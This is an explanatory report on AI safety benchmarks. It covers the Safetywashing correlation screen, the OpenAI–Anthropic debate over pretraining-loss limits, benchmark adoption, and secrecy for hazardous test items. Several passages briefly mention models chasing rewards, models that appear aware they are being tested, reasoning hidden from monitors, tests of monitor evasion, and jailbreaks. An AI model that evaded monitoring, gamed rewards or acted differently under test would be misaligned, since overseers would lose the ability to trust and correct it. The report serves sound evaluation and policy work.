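*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical check for whether a safety test tracks general ability. The title refers to presenting general gains in ability as gains in safety. If bigger models automatically do better on a "safety" test, a developer can raise its score by training a bigger model, and a funder who paid for the test to steer developers towards safety has given them another reason to scale up.

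The method starts with a table *B* of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each ability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, and 26 chat models. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores were more spread out.

Next they looked for the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this mix the first principal component, or PC₁. Model *i*'s capabilities score is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, the sum of its rescaled benchmark results, each multiplied by its weight. This number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores. It was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, and −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen 1.5.

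Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and again by the safety test, with the safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which for *n* models without ties is:

1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

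About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had a high correlation with ability. They treated any correlation under 40% as low. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
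|---|---|
| Whether an AI judge likes a model's answers (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Whether people prefer a model's answers (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA); resistance to a fixed set of attacks | High |
| Bias; resistance to attacks that adapt to the model | Low |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear; withholding knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | Negative |

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Stronger models answer more of them correctly, which counts as a worse result when WMDP is used as a safety test. Making a model forget the material improves safety, but training it to answer correctly would do harm. The benchmark's steering value therefore depends partly on whether developers treat a low or a high score as success.

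The results for attacks suggest that intuition is an unreliable guide to what a benchmark measures. Fixed and adaptive attacks both test resistance to attack, but the fixed attacks mostly measured ability and the adaptive ones did not. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommends that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with ability, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that won't shrink as models improve.

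### Objections to the screen

One reader of that summary pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also received more safety work, so capability and safety could be correlated even if capability doesn't itself make models safer. A benchmark's makers could also lower the correlation by including more models with special safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on which models are chosen and are not evidence of causation, and thought the method made most sense within one family of models built with similar techniques.

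Twenty-six models is also a small sample, and models from the same company are not independent. Even if all 26 were, Chatbot Arena's 62.1% would be compatible with a true correlation from about 30% to 80%. A funder shouldn't reject one proposal at 45% and accept another at 35% because of that difference alone.

The correlation also doesn't show how much the scores vary. If every model scores between 50% and 52% on a safety test, and stronger models always score slightly higher, the correlation is perfect. But a two-point gain is too small for anyone to advertise a bigger model as a safety breakthrough, and a good safety technique might raise the score by 30 points. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The correlations may also change as models improve. TruthfulQA's correlation was lower among weaker models,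 and the researchers thought sycophancy might follow the same pattern.

A high correlation can even be an advantage for forecasters. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways of predicting how well agents will do. Some of these first predict the principal component of many benchmark scores, then use it to predict agents' results. Ren and colleagues use the same kind of component to identify weak safety tests.

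A test whose scores closely track general ability adds little to an index that forecasters already have, but it may still matter for a decision. A government that wants to know when models can hack into power stations needs a hacking test, even if hacking skill rises exactly in step with everything else. Ren and colleagues meant their screen for tests on which researchers try to raise scores and excluded diagnostic tests, so a funder shouldn't use it to reject a hacking test.

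### Whether to limit AI by how well it predicts text

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a measure of how well a model predicts text, which uses no test questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over some test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For both, lower values mean better prediction.

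Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argued that developers should use the measure to inform shared safety standards, but conceded that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

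Pachocki proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman also called on November 30 for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

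### What the loss figures add to forecasts

The figures gave forecasters new information. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the new pace, that model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, instead of almost a year and a half.

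It is less clear what forecasters should expect at a loss of 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. It also notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss therefore did not reflect the speed-up that showed up in Epoch AI's index in 2024, when much of the progress came from later stages of training. Progress on the index, however, has not sped up nearly as much as progress on loss did in 2026, so a forecaster would want both measures.

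Publishing loss probably steers developers very little by itself, because pretraining already consists of lowering it. A steep curve may still alarm a rival or excite an investor. A binding limit on how low loss can go would steer developers much more, because it would give companies a reason to keep the official figure high and improve their models in other ways.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer had roughly that worry. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and called loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

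Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model with rewards. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's figures comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
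| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. This is strong evidence against limiting loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, because Pachocki included other measurements and acknowledged that loss misses progress outside pretraining.

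Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse. They might change how they end pretraining, or train partly for something other than the next token, and still have an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so companies would lose almost nothing by doing this. A company could get a worse score on a broad ability index only by selling a worse product or cheating on the test, which auditors are more likely to notice.

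Kaplan expects that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller models, and he considers that more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and intense training on one badly designed reward can make a model habitually chase scores or misbehave.

In support, Kaplan gave misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest model after pretraining, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models' safety ranking matches their ability ranking exactly. All four belong to one family, and one of the researchers behind the "Safetywashing" screen thought such comparisons made most sense within a family. But four models would fall into this order by chance one time in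 24, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary.

### What each side assumes about steering

OpenAI's leaders treat great intelligence as a danger in itself. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI also fears that models with stronger pretraining will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Someone who holds these views will want to limit pretraining even if companies then do somewhat more reinforcement learning.

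Kaplan assumes that companies would switch to reinforcement learning on a large scale, and that ability gained this way would be riskier than the same ability gained through pretraining. Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve too. Neither side has measured how much extra reinforcement learning a limit would cause, and the four audit scores don't help estimate it.

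In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raised some of the same concerns two days before Kaplan's article but still favored the limit. They think companies could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. As an absurd example of gaming, they describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but admit that it may be unclear whether subtler changes, such as a new training objective, count as gaming.

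Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused discoveries. Under a limit, companies would keep finding better training methods without using them in their biggest models. If the limit ended or somebody broke it, progress could jump. This is the reverse of Christiano's trade, with slower progress now and faster progress later. They think it is worth making unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good. They would like the limit much better if it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

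Pachocki acknowledged that loss doesn't capture the effects of later training. Larsen and colleagues answer that an incomplete limit still slows companies down, and that the industry can add rules about later training once a standard exists. That is reasonable if reinforcement learning is only a slower way to get the same result. If it is a more dangerous way, as Kaplan believes, companies could do a lot of damage before anyone added the missing rules.

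Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track an ability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test models before release, which both companies have promised to allow. Using several measures would make it harder for a company to hide progress by shifting effort from one kind of training to another, but it could still train a model to do badly on the tests that count towards a limit. The evaluators would therefore need to inspect the training as well as the scores.

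## Predicting before release whether developers will adopt a benchmark as a target

In the earlier example of an ability test with $3 million of benefits, the funder should pay only if the chance that developers will train for it is below 30%. She has to estimate that chance before anyone has seen the finished test. Her main evidence comes from studies of which benchmarks people use and from what happened to the benchmarks Open Philanthropy funded after its 2023 call.

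### What counts as adoption

A prediction about adoption is only useful if two people can later agree on whether it came true. Outsiders can observe three kinds.

Headline adoption means that companies cite the benchmark when they launch new models. A practical rule is to count a benchmark as adopted when at least two release reports cite it, since a single company may have picked an obscure benchmark because its model happened to do well on it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses this threshold to select benchmarks from the main results tables of five 2026 release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

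Training adoption means somebody has published training data or a training environment based on the benchmark, as happened with SWE-bench. Companies rarely publish what they train on, so the number of benchmarks known to be adopted this way is a minimum.

Safety adoption means that companies or governments use a benchmark's scores only as evidence about risk. A benchmark with only this kind of adoption is not a developer target. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons, among the benchmarks xAI reported for Grok 4.1. Few customers choose a chatbot for that knowledge, so xAI presumably reported the score as safety evidence.

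Anyone checking a prediction also has to look at who reported each score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. If that party was a university or a leaderboard operator, the score doesn't show that the developer cared about the benchmark.

### Adoption and acceleration

A benchmark can become a target without speeding up AI, because developers may have had an equally good private test or would soon have built one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that developers will train for LedgerTest, but an 80% chance that they would otherwise have trained just as well on some other bookkeeping test. The grant then has a 12% chance (60% × 20%) of speeding up AI, which is under the 30% limit. The funder should discount the benefits of LedgerTest in the same way if the other test would have been public, but not if it would have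 been private, because outsiders would have learned nothing from a private test.

A developer can also copy a benchmark's idea, or use its scores as a guide, without ever mentioning it. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market with six AI developers who start with a rough idea of what each benchmark rewards and correct it whenever a score differs from what they expected. When the simulated evaluator kept its test items and their weights private, the gap between scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to investigate, since they wrote the simulation's rules, including the one that lets developers learn from their scores. Real developers can surely learn from their scores too, so a count of launch announcements and published training data will miss some of a benchmark's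 influence.

### How few benchmarks get much use

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among the language datasets with first results in 2018, researchers had used the most popular 22% in as many papers as the rest combined.

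Downloads are even more concentrated. According to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), 82 of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, accounted for 80% of all downloads. But many of those datasets are not benchmarks.

The best count of companies' own choices is in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues. They went through the official reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found 416 candidate benchmarks. They then combined some versions and dropped benchmarks with scores for fewer than three models, which left 158. GPQA Diamond had scores for 74 models, AIME 2025 (an American high school mathematics contest) for 61, and SWE-bench for 57. Ten benchmarks account for about 28% of the total number of scores, and about 30 account for half.

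Companies also keep reporting some benchmarks long after they stop being informative. Zhu and colleagues found MMLU scores for 21 of the 117 models, although the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that companies no longer report MMLU.

The figure of 158 out of 416, or 38%, overstates the usual chance of adoption because the 416 leave out every benchmark that no company mentioned. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* is a better starting point because it begins with 56 benchmarks and then looks for them in 11 model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Eight of the releases used MMLU or its harder successor MMLU-Pro, but only five of the 56 benchmarks, or 9%, appeared in any release. Some of those five were probably included as safety evidence, so the share used as headline results may be lower. But the share could be higher for tests of ability, since the 56 include tests of bias and sycophancy,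 which companies seldom advertise. Without other information, a funder might reasonably start from a 10% chance of headline adoption.

### What popular benchmarks have in common

Ott and colleagues also compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular.

| | Popular | Unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| Had its own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author from a top company or university | 50% | 20% |
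| Median number of kinds of task | 2 | 1 |
| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

The difference for competitions could easily be due to chance. The other three differences probably aren't, but they are less useful for prediction than they look. Authors from top institutions were 2.5 times as common among the popular datasets, so learning that a proposal has such an author should raise a 10% estimate of adoption to only about 22%. Even that increase is probably too large, because the comparison leaves out datasets of middling popularity. 13 of the 20 popular datasets had no leaderboard of their own, so a dataset can become popular without one.

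Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 benchmarks for three safety problems in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. One of the problems was jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. They measured the standing of each benchmark's most prominent author by h-index, the largest number *h* such that the person has written *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. This h-index had a correlation of 0.71 with the benchmark's citations per day. Benchmarks whose code ran without changes also had more citations than those with no available code, but those whose code needed fixing had no clear advantage.

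Well-written code, by contrast, made no detectable difference. The researchers spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks, and only 39% worked without changes. So a funder shouldn't assume that developers will ignore a badly made benchmark.

Chu and colleagues used citations because nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks people run. Citations are a weak measure of use. When Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited 20 benchmark datasets, only a small fraction reported any results on them. A famous author may also attract citations without attracting users. The same problem affects *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, in which Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) combined citations with the popularity of each benchmark's code and divided the credit among the authors' institutions. On a scale from 0 (all institutions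 have equal influence) to 1 (one institution has all of it), they got 0.89. This is good evidence that a few institutions get most of the attention, but it doesn't show whose tests developers train on.

### What became of the 2023 grants

Open Philanthropy's call led to $25 million in grants. Records of 13 of them total $16.2 million. About $6.2 million of this was for tests of hacking, $4.6 million for biology and other science, $3.2 million for AI research, and only $2.1 million for software, office work and data science, the subjects with the most obvious customers.

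The funder hoped that the benchmarks would show whether AI agents could soon replace people in large professions, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up research. The grant records contain no prediction of whether developers would adopt a particular benchmark, but readers can still compare each grant's purpose with what happened.

| Grantee | Amount | What to test | Adoption by developers |
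|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | Safety (LAB-Bench) |
| Stanford, Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | Hacking | Safety (Cybench) |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Hacking | No headline adoption |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Judging, repeating and doing research | No headline adoption |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | No headline adoption |
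| Princeton, Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | Headline and training (SWE-bench, which came before the grant) |
| Stanford, Tatsunori Hashimoto | $880,000 | Ideas for machine learning research | No headline adoption |
| Princeton, Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | AI research | No headline adoption |
| University of Illinois, Daniel Kang | $800,000 | Hacking | No headline adoption |
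| Carnegie Mellon, Graham Neubig | $547,452 | Web-based office and software work | No headline adoption (TheAgentCompany) |
| Cambridge | $517,693 | Data science | No headline adoption |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Hacking | No headline adoption |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Speeding up AI research | No headline adoption |

"No headline adoption" means that none of the 158 benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues counted is recognizably a product of the grant. The records don't name the finished benchmarks, so the matches involve some guesswork. The count also leaves out any benchmark with scores for only one or two models.

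Government institutes have used Cybench and LAB-Bench in pre-release testing, which is the kind of adoption a safety funder would want. Neither benchmark is among the 158. Coefficient Giving reports that evaluators have used other tasks from the program privately. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Its page *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the Stanford grant to July 2024, a month before Cybench appeared. Good Ventures dates the FutureHouse award to March, four months before LAB-Bench. A funder who sees a proposal this close to release can probably inspect many of the tasks before she predicts who will use them.

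Even before LAB-Bench was released, FutureHouse, the AI developer that made it, was certain to adopt it as a target. Open Philanthropy described FutureHouse as a nonprofit that aims to build "semi-autonomous AIs that can conduct scientific research". *LAB-Bench* says the benchmark's 2,457 questions should help FutureHouse measure progress towards automating science.

Timing may partly explain why developers haven't headlined Cybench scores. Zhu and colleagues found scores for six models on CyberGym, a newer hacking benchmark, so some companies now advertise this ability. A hacking test funded today might be more likely to become a target than one funded in 2024.

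Narasimhan's group at Princeton published SWE-bench in October 2023, before Open Philanthropy opened its call. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*, a copy of the grant record, dates the award to May 2024, so the grant can't have caused the original benchmark, though it may have helped the group extend it. SWE-Bench Multilingual, a later version, has scores for 21 of the 117 models. A funder in May 2024 had very good reason to expect that developers would adopt the group's next software benchmark.

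The Carnegie Mellon grant was for testing AI on web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The result appears to be TheAgentCompany, a benchmark released in December 2024 in which an agent works at a simulated software company. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) has scores on it for only 14 models, all taken from a third party's leaderboard, though a funder might have expected developers to compete for the top score because such work is commercially valuable. The paper has scores for 59 models on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work released five months later. One likely reason for the difference is that TheAgentCompany takes more effort to set up, because it requires a set of internal websites and simulated coworkers.

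Open Philanthropy paid for Narayanan's benchmark of AI research abilities, and his group released CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers. It isn't among the 158 either. The absence of headlines is less reassuring here, because developers have strong reasons to want AI that can do research. They could be working on this ability with private tests and not want to advertise their progress.

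### The criticism of the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants

As mentioned earlier, defun (July 2024) objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least these two grants had gone to professors who build AI agents. When the call launched, Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had said he expected grantees to put most of their effort into measurement.

The most detailed reply argued, in part, that developers who want a target will use another benchmark of similar quality if this one doesn't exist, whereas the public may have no other way to find out how AI is doing. The commenter was still mildly skeptical of the grants and suspected that most such projects turn out "kind of underwhelming". He thought the amounts were normal for academic grants but a little high. Another commenter argued that $1.5 million was probably too much if it drew one more academic into AI safety,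 but almost certainly worthwhile if it drew ten.

Later events mostly support the reply. TheAgentCompany never became a headline benchmark, and developers turned to Terminal-Bench instead. SWE-bench became a major target, but it would have become one without the grant.

The critic was right that people who build agents have the skills and the motive to turn a benchmark into training material. Some of SWE-bench's creators did so when they released SWE-smith. A funder trying to predict this should therefore ask what else an applicant is working on. By that standard, the critic missed the clearest case, FutureHouse, which had openly declared its aim and received nearly twice as much as the other two grantees combined.

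### Features visible before release

A funder can check at least six features of a proposal that seem to make adoption more likely. All of them have exceptions.

| Feature | Case for | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial relevance | SWE-bench, 57 models | TheAgentCompany; AIME 2025, which has 61 models although nobody buys contest mathematics |
| Low starting score | Humanity's Last Exam, 56 models | FrontierMath, 9 models |
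| Automatic scoring | All of the ten most reported benchmarks | Cybench and LAB-Bench |
| Ease of running | AIME 2025, with 30 questions whose answers are whole numbers | LAB-Bench, mostly simple multiple choice |
| Authors' standing | More common among popular datasets | Most of the university grants above |
| An earlier version that developers already use | SWE-Bench Multilingual, 21 models | None among these grants |

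Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath both consist of extremely hard questions, and the best models did very badly on both at first. Anyone can download most of Humanity's Last Exam and run it, while Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private. A low starting score gives developers room to show progress, but it probably matters less if they can't easily run the test themselves.

Automatic scoring seems nearly necessary for headline adoption, because companies want to test every new model cheaply. It is a poor predictor by itself, since most unused benchmarks are also scored automatically. The strongest sign of adoption in these cases is an earlier version that developers already report, but the evidence for this comes from a single family of benchmarks.

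The sample is far too small to say how much weight each feature deserves. If the Princeton grant counts as a success, one grant in 13 led to headline adoption. The true rate for grants like these could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 36%. The features also tend to occur together, because well-known groups often choose commercially important subjects and write code that works.

### How a funder could score her own predictions

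Before approving a grant, a funder could write down the chance of headline, training and safety adoption within two years of the benchmark's release. She should also list the developers whose announcements she will check, and ask someone who opposes the grant to make a separate forecast. Finally, she should estimate the chance that developers would have used an equally good test anyway. Nobody can check that estimate directly, but a similar benchmark from another group within a few months would be evidence that the chance was high.

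The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the average, over all the grants, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if adoption happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Here is how three invented forecasters would have scored on headline adoption for the 13 grants, again counting the Princeton grant as a success.

| Forecaster's rule | Brier score |
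|---|---|
| 10% for every grant | 0.072 |
| 60% for the three grants on software, office work and data science, 5% for the rest | 0.070 |
| 60% for the group whose benchmark developers already used, 5% for the rest | 0.015 |

Predicting adoption from commercial relevance would have worked hardly better than giving every grant the same 10% chance. The last rule scores very well, but it is easy to pick a winning rule after the fact, and one lucky guess about Princeton would produce the same score.

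A funder who makes a dozen grants a year would need many years to find out whether she can predict adoption. She can learn much faster by also forecasting the adoption of benchmarks she didn't fund. If she picked 100 new ones from a conference each year and about 10% of them became headline results, she would have ten successes to learn from after two years. Several funders could share the work and compare their scores. The proposals they turned down also belong on the list, because some applicants will find money elsewhere.

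## Withholding tests and results that could do harm

A funder who expects developers to train for a benchmark may still want to fund it if part of the test is kept secret. Secrecy can also keep dangerous material away from criminals. But it makes a test harder to check and less convincing, so funders should know which harm they want to prevent before they ask for secrecy.

### Three reasons for secrecy

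Some test items contain dangerous information. Suppose GridTest, the hypothetical test of whether a model can break into power stations, includes a working attack on control software that real stations use, so anyone who downloads the test gets the attack. GridTest's makers can replace that software with a fictional system and still publish every model's score, because a score doesn't reveal how to break in.

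Other items, such as LedgerTest's folders, are harmless to read, but publishing them lets developers train on them. LedgerTest's makers can publish a few examples and keep the rest as a held-out test.

Results can also show other developers how to make progress. Suppose a company lets an evaluator investigate why its model's LedgerTest score doubled in a month, and the evaluator traces the gain to a cheap new training method. Hiding the folders would not keep the method secret, but the evaluator could publish the doubling without the explanation, or share the explanation only with people who don't build AI.

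| Reason to withhold | What to withhold | What can usually stay public |
|---|---|---|
| The items teach something dangerous | The dangerous questions and answers | Scores and harmless questions |
| Developers could train on the items | A representative set of items | Scores and some examples |
| The results show others how to progress | Training methods and other technical details | The main conclusions |

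Holding back test items to catch memorization may do little to prevent harm. If GridTest's makers held back a random fifth of the items, there would still be an 80% chance that the published part contained the working attack.

### Filtering a test and publishing the rest

WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for weapons, is a well-documented case of filtering. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security into three levels. The aim is for models to keep general science and lack directly dangerous knowledge. WMDP's questions come from the level in between, which covers steps that lead up to something dangerous or form part of it. A model that does well on them may also know dangerous things, but the questions don't contain a usable recipe.

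The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000. The makers immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as too sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Lawyers then helped assess whether publication complied with American export controls. The makers also left out some areas of biology entirely, because even a list of topics can reveal sensitive information.

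Extra reviewers help a lot if their mistakes are independent. If each of three experts catches 70% of dangerous questions, one expert misses 30 in 100, but all three miss only about 3. If each also wrongly flags 5% of harmless questions, and a single flag removes a question, the three would discard about 14% of the harmless ones. That loss is small at about $50 a question, so giving every reviewer a veto makes more sense for test questions than for whole grants. Extra reviewers help less if they all trained in the same field and overlook the same danger.

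The makers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive but used them in a private experiment. Two open models scored about as well on these as on the published biology questions, which suggests that the published questions are a reasonable guide to knowledge of the more sensitive material. With only 122 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

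Anyone can use a public test to develop safeguards. Li and colleagues used WMDP to test "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. One model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on MMLU's general exam questions fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Unlearning also removed too much knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, a flaw that other researchers can now measure and try to fix. Li and colleagues complain that companies' private tests prevent this kind of research.

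### Holding back a part, or sharing on request

FutureHouse published about four fifths of LAB-Bench's biology questions and kept about 490 private to check for memorization. The questions cover ordinary skills, such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences, and the private ones are no more dangerous than the rest. If a model is equally good at both parts and scores around 50%, the difference between its two scores will have a standard error of about 2.5 points. A gap of ten points would therefore be strong evidence of memorization.

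FutureHouse can test its own biology AI on withheld questions that its rivals have never seen. A funder could avoid giving a developer this advantage by having someone who doesn't develop AI hold those questions.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and several partners developed the Virology Capabilities Test, announced in 2025, and share its 322 questions only on request. The questions ask for help with laboratory work that has gone wrong. The developers consider this help inherently dual-use, because honest virologists need it and someone trying to grow a dangerous virus would too. Filtering, which worked for WMDP, would not work here because removing the troubleshooting would leave nothing to test.

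The test's makers published the scores but share the questions only on request. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A reader who suspects that the experts did badly because the questions were unfair can't look them up, but a qualified skeptic can ask for access. Sharing on request therefore allows much better checking than total secrecy, provided the makers don't limit access to people who already agree with them.

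### Tests that stay with companies and governments

Companies and governments keep many of the tests they build private. They decide what is hazardous, and outsiders have to trust both the questions and the scoring.

A government also needs access to the model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister answered a question about Anthropic on December 3 by saying that the AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before release. He didn't list the models, so the public can't tell how many were released without this testing.

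The strictest tests are classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear knowledge in 2024, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The law determines much of what is too hazardous to share, and most of Anthropic's staff could not legally learn which answers would be most worrying. In 2025 the agency therefore gave the company a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter for dangerous conversations. Secret tests can improve safeguards in this way, but they will not persuade anyone who distrusts the testers.

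| Restriction | Case | How the makers judged the hazard | Who can check the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Cybench | Tasks came from public hacking contests | Anyone |
| Filtered release | WMDP | Experts' flags, extra checks, export-control review | Anyone, except for the removed questions |
| Part held back | LAB-Bench | The private part guards against training | Anyone, for four fifths of it |
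| Shared on request | Virology Capabilities Test | The skill itself is dual-use | People the makers approve |
| Kept in-house | Companies' and governments' own tests | The holder decides | Staff and chosen partners |
| Classified | American nuclear tests | Secrecy law and officials' judgment | People with clearance |

### Tests of hacking

Most well-known hacking tests are public. Cybench's 40 tasks come from past contests, and contestants had already posted solutions to many of them. CyberGym uses 1,507 software flaws that programmers have since fixed. Attackers learn little from these tests that they couldn't read elsewhere, and defenders can use the tests to choose tools that find holes in their own systems.

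Li and colleagues made a similar judgment about WMDP's computer security questions. They didn't order the extra round of checks for these, though they included only very simple tasks on writing attack code. They also warned that removing a model's knowledge of hacking may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggested that companies keep an unrestricted version for approved users such as security professionals. Test makers could offer their most sensitive tasks to the same users.

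Unlike the danger of a virus, the danger of a software flaw also fades as users install a fix. AI agents tested in CyberGym found flaws that nobody had reported, and the researchers told the programs' maintainers privately. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days for a fix before they publish the details. Coefficient Giving wanted tests of whether models can find zero-day flaws, and a test built from newly found ones could follow the same schedule. Each task would stay secret until most users had installed the fix. Working attack code should probably stay secret for longer, because some hospitals and factories rarely update their machines, and people with little skill can use code that somebody else has written.

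For hacking tests, the bigger problem is usually that developers may train on the tasks, since companies sell AI that finds security holes. A funder can reasonably let the makers publish old tasks and ask them to withhold new ones. Developers can still imitate the old tasks, so the funder has to decide whether the benefit to defenders justifies publishing them.

### Who would train for a weapons test

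Developers have good reasons not to want a high score on a weapons test. Few customers pay for help with weapons, a high score would bring bad press, and the company's own policy may then require expensive safeguards. Some safety researchers therefore worry much less about developers training models to do well on weapons tests than on tests of AI research.

That argument is weaker when the skill has legitimate uses. A drug company would pay for a model that can troubleshoot a failed virology experiment, so a developer might improve that skill without any interest in weapons. Developers have even more reason to train for tests of general biology.

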